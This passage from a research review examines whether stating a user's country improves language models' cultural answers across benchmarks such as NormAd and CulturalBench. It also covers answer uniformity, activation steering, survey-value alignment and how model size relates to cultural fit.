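Naming the country raised scores by 57 points for cities but only 11 for CulturalBench, which comes closest to everyday norms. It helped even less in NormAd, since the fact that someone lives in Egypt doesn't indicate what Egyptians do with the last of their food.

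The gap also combines the effects of two changes, one in the language and one in the stated country. If a model reads English better than Bengali, part of its gap for Bangladesh comes from language ability rather than culture. The widest gap, 68 points, was for Bengali in Aya 8B, a model built to be multilingual. GPT-4o's gap has another source. When no country was stated, it refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. The measure counts these refusals against the model, although it is reasonable to decline to guess where a stranger lives.

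When the researchers put just one local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", before the question, the gap fell sharply in every model. A user who mentions a local dish may therefore give enough context without naming the country.

Veselovsky and colleagues included one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but gave it a different prompt from the instruct version. The base model's prompt began with two solved examples, neither about culture, and one gave Venus instead of Mercury as the planet closest to the sun. A difference between the two versions could therefore come from the prompt as easily as from alignment training.

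### More local, more uniform

Stating the country has a drawback when the model writes freely, because its answers become more uniform. Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story or a recipe for a local dish, and had each model answer every prompt 30 times. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated how similar the answers to the same prompt were, with a higher score meaning more uniform answers.

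| Similarity of answers | No country stated | Country stated | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 | 0.025 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.007 |

The answers became more alike in every model. The increase in similarity was slightly smaller in the larger model of each family, but a difference of 0.005 or 0.006 is within the margin of error, so model size had no clear effect.

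Some of this uniformity comes from the user's request. Thirty recipes for Turkish dishes will resemble one another more than thirty recipes for dishes from any country, even if each is different and authentic. The measure can't distinguish this similarity from the similarity produced when a model repeatedly writes about the same dish.

The researchers therefore had GPT-4o compare pairs of texts by Gemma 2 9B and pick the more stereotypical one, with ties allowed. Texts written with a stated country won 13–40% of their comparisons, depending on the language, compared with about 1% for texts written without one. But GPT-4o also judged the texts with a stated country more faithful to the culture, with win rates of 15–27% against 3–12%. A text that never mentions Turkey can hardly contain a Turkish stereotype or be faithful to Turkish culture. No people from the five countries judged the texts,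 so the result depends on what GPT-4o classifies as a stereotype.

When asked for advice about manners, a model told "I live in India" may present the best-known custom as if every Indian household followed it. Unless most people share the custom, that answer may be wrong for users whose region or religion has a different one.

Veselovsky and colleagues tried to avoid the cost by changing the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. They recorded the activity at one layer of Gemma 2 9B for questions with and without a stated country, and subtracted the averages:

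v = average activity with the country − average activity without it

The researchers then added a multiple of the vector v to the model's activity while it answered questions that named no country. This raised the share of local answers from 56% to 70% for Turkey and from 60% to 67% for France. When the prompt stated the country, the shares were 91% and 90%. The steered texts were more varied than those written with a stated country, and GPT-4o rated them less stereotypical in four of the five languages, all except French.

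With only two options, v might have steered the model away from the American answer without steering it toward any particular country. To check this, the researchers offered five options, each from a different country. With v, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 53% for Turkey but only from 23% to 31% for France. Stating the country raised it to 84% and 86%, respectively. At least on questions with a right answer, changing the model's activity does not yet work as well as telling it where the user lives.

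### Survey values

Tao and colleagues measured how much naming a country helps on questions about values. For 71–81% of countries and territories, naming the country brought GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to that country's own position on the Inglehart–Welzel map than when they answered as an average human being. For the rest, the models did no better or did worse. The result is evidence that naming a country usually helps with survey values. It doesn't show whether larger models benefit more, because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models.

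In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared models of different sizes within one family. They wrote prompts in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, named no country, and relied on the language to suggest the culture. They asked the model to imagine a researcher who interviews ten representative citizens about a topic, such as whether divorce is justifiable, and to summarize the citizens' answers. They then used GPT-3.5 to label each imagined citizen as for or against, ranked the topics by the share of citizens in favour, and correlated this ranking with the one from real survey answers in each country.

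One study tested Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B and three successive OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Its regression used each model's average score on ordinary tests in the language, such as reading comprehension or knowledge of idioms, as the predictor instead of model size. For Gemma, better scores went with closer agreement with local values in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, while the relationship was negative in Dutch and not significant in Danish or Portuguese.

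Gemma's result depends heavily on its smallest model, which did poorly on almost everything. It scored 11.5% on a test of Danish idioms, compared with 73.5% for the 9B model and 80.2% for the 27B model. In English, agreement with most of the English-speaking countries studied stayed flat or fell between 9B and 27B, and rose steadily only for Canada and Northern Ireland. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that general ability may help up to a threshold, after which other factors matter more. Llama 2 Chat's results with NormAd's written rules also improved greatly between the two smaller models and not after that, but three models per family are too few to locate a threshold.

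Even within the Gemma family, the models differ in training as well as size. Google trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a more capable model, a method called distillation, but trained the 27B model in the ordinary way. If distillation passes on the more capable model's behavior, the 9B model may behave more like the 27B model than its size would suggest.

The most important predictor in the regression was how consistently a model answered when the researchers reworded a question. The models were less consistent than repeated samples of survey respondents from a single country, especially outside English. A larger model that gives more consistent answers would therefore agree better with a survey of Danes, for example, even if it had learned nothing about Denmark. The highest correlation with any population was only about 0.4.

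Size also had no uniform effect on whether models leaned toward American values. In Dutch, larger Gemma models leaned less toward American values than smaller ones. In Portuguese, none of the six models favoured American values over those of Portugal and Brazil, so there was no such lean to reduce.

### Larger and newer models

One comparison of models from the same family did name a country in its prompts, though it measured curiosity instead of norms. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) told models to assume they were from a particular country and write questions that people there might ask. They compared these with real Yahoo! Answers questions from 18 countries. On four measures of style, such as how ambiguous the questions were, Llama 3 8B's questions were about as close to people's as Llama 3 70B's, with average distances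 of 0.25 and 0.27.

The models also ranked 16 topics by how much they would interest people in the country. The 8B model's rankings correlated weakly with those from Yahoo! Answers (0.17), and the 70B model's correlated slightly negatively (−0.09). The human rankings are a doubtful standard because many topics seem to have tied, which would explain why the top topics for India, Australia, Britain and the Philippines are in alphabetical order, starting with arts and beauty. Borah and colleagues propose that heavier preference tuning made the larger models more generic and Western, but they didn't compare the models before and after tuning.

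Because companies no longer publish model sizes, people sometimes treat newer models as if they were larger. This is risky because a new model may be a smaller one, distilled from an older model to make it cheaper to run. Scores also don't rise steadily with each release. GPT-5.4 compressed the differences between the 90 societies more than GPT-5 did, and GPT-5.6-luna barely beat the much older Mistral-7B on NormAd's yes and no stories when given only the country. Gemini-3.8-flash did far better, but its developer changed much more than size.

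Comparing NormAd scores across papers is even less reliable. Borah and colleagues removed the neutral stories and allowed only two answers, so always answering yes would score 52% on their version, compared with 36% on the original. The 70.5% they report for an ordinary prompt, in experiments built on Llama 3 8B, is therefore not directly comparable to the 71.3% that Llama 2 Chat 70B achieved with the written rule.

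Their experiment is more useful as a test of whether a small model uses context better after reasoning about it. When the model wrote and answered one or two questions about the situation before judging a story, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 72.1%. Accuracy was 71.1% when the questions came from a version that the researchers had trained to write them. These gains are about as small as GPT-5.6-luna's gain from writing a short rationale first. A model that hasn't learned the Egyptian rule about clean plates can write a question about whether there is one, but it still has to supply the answer.
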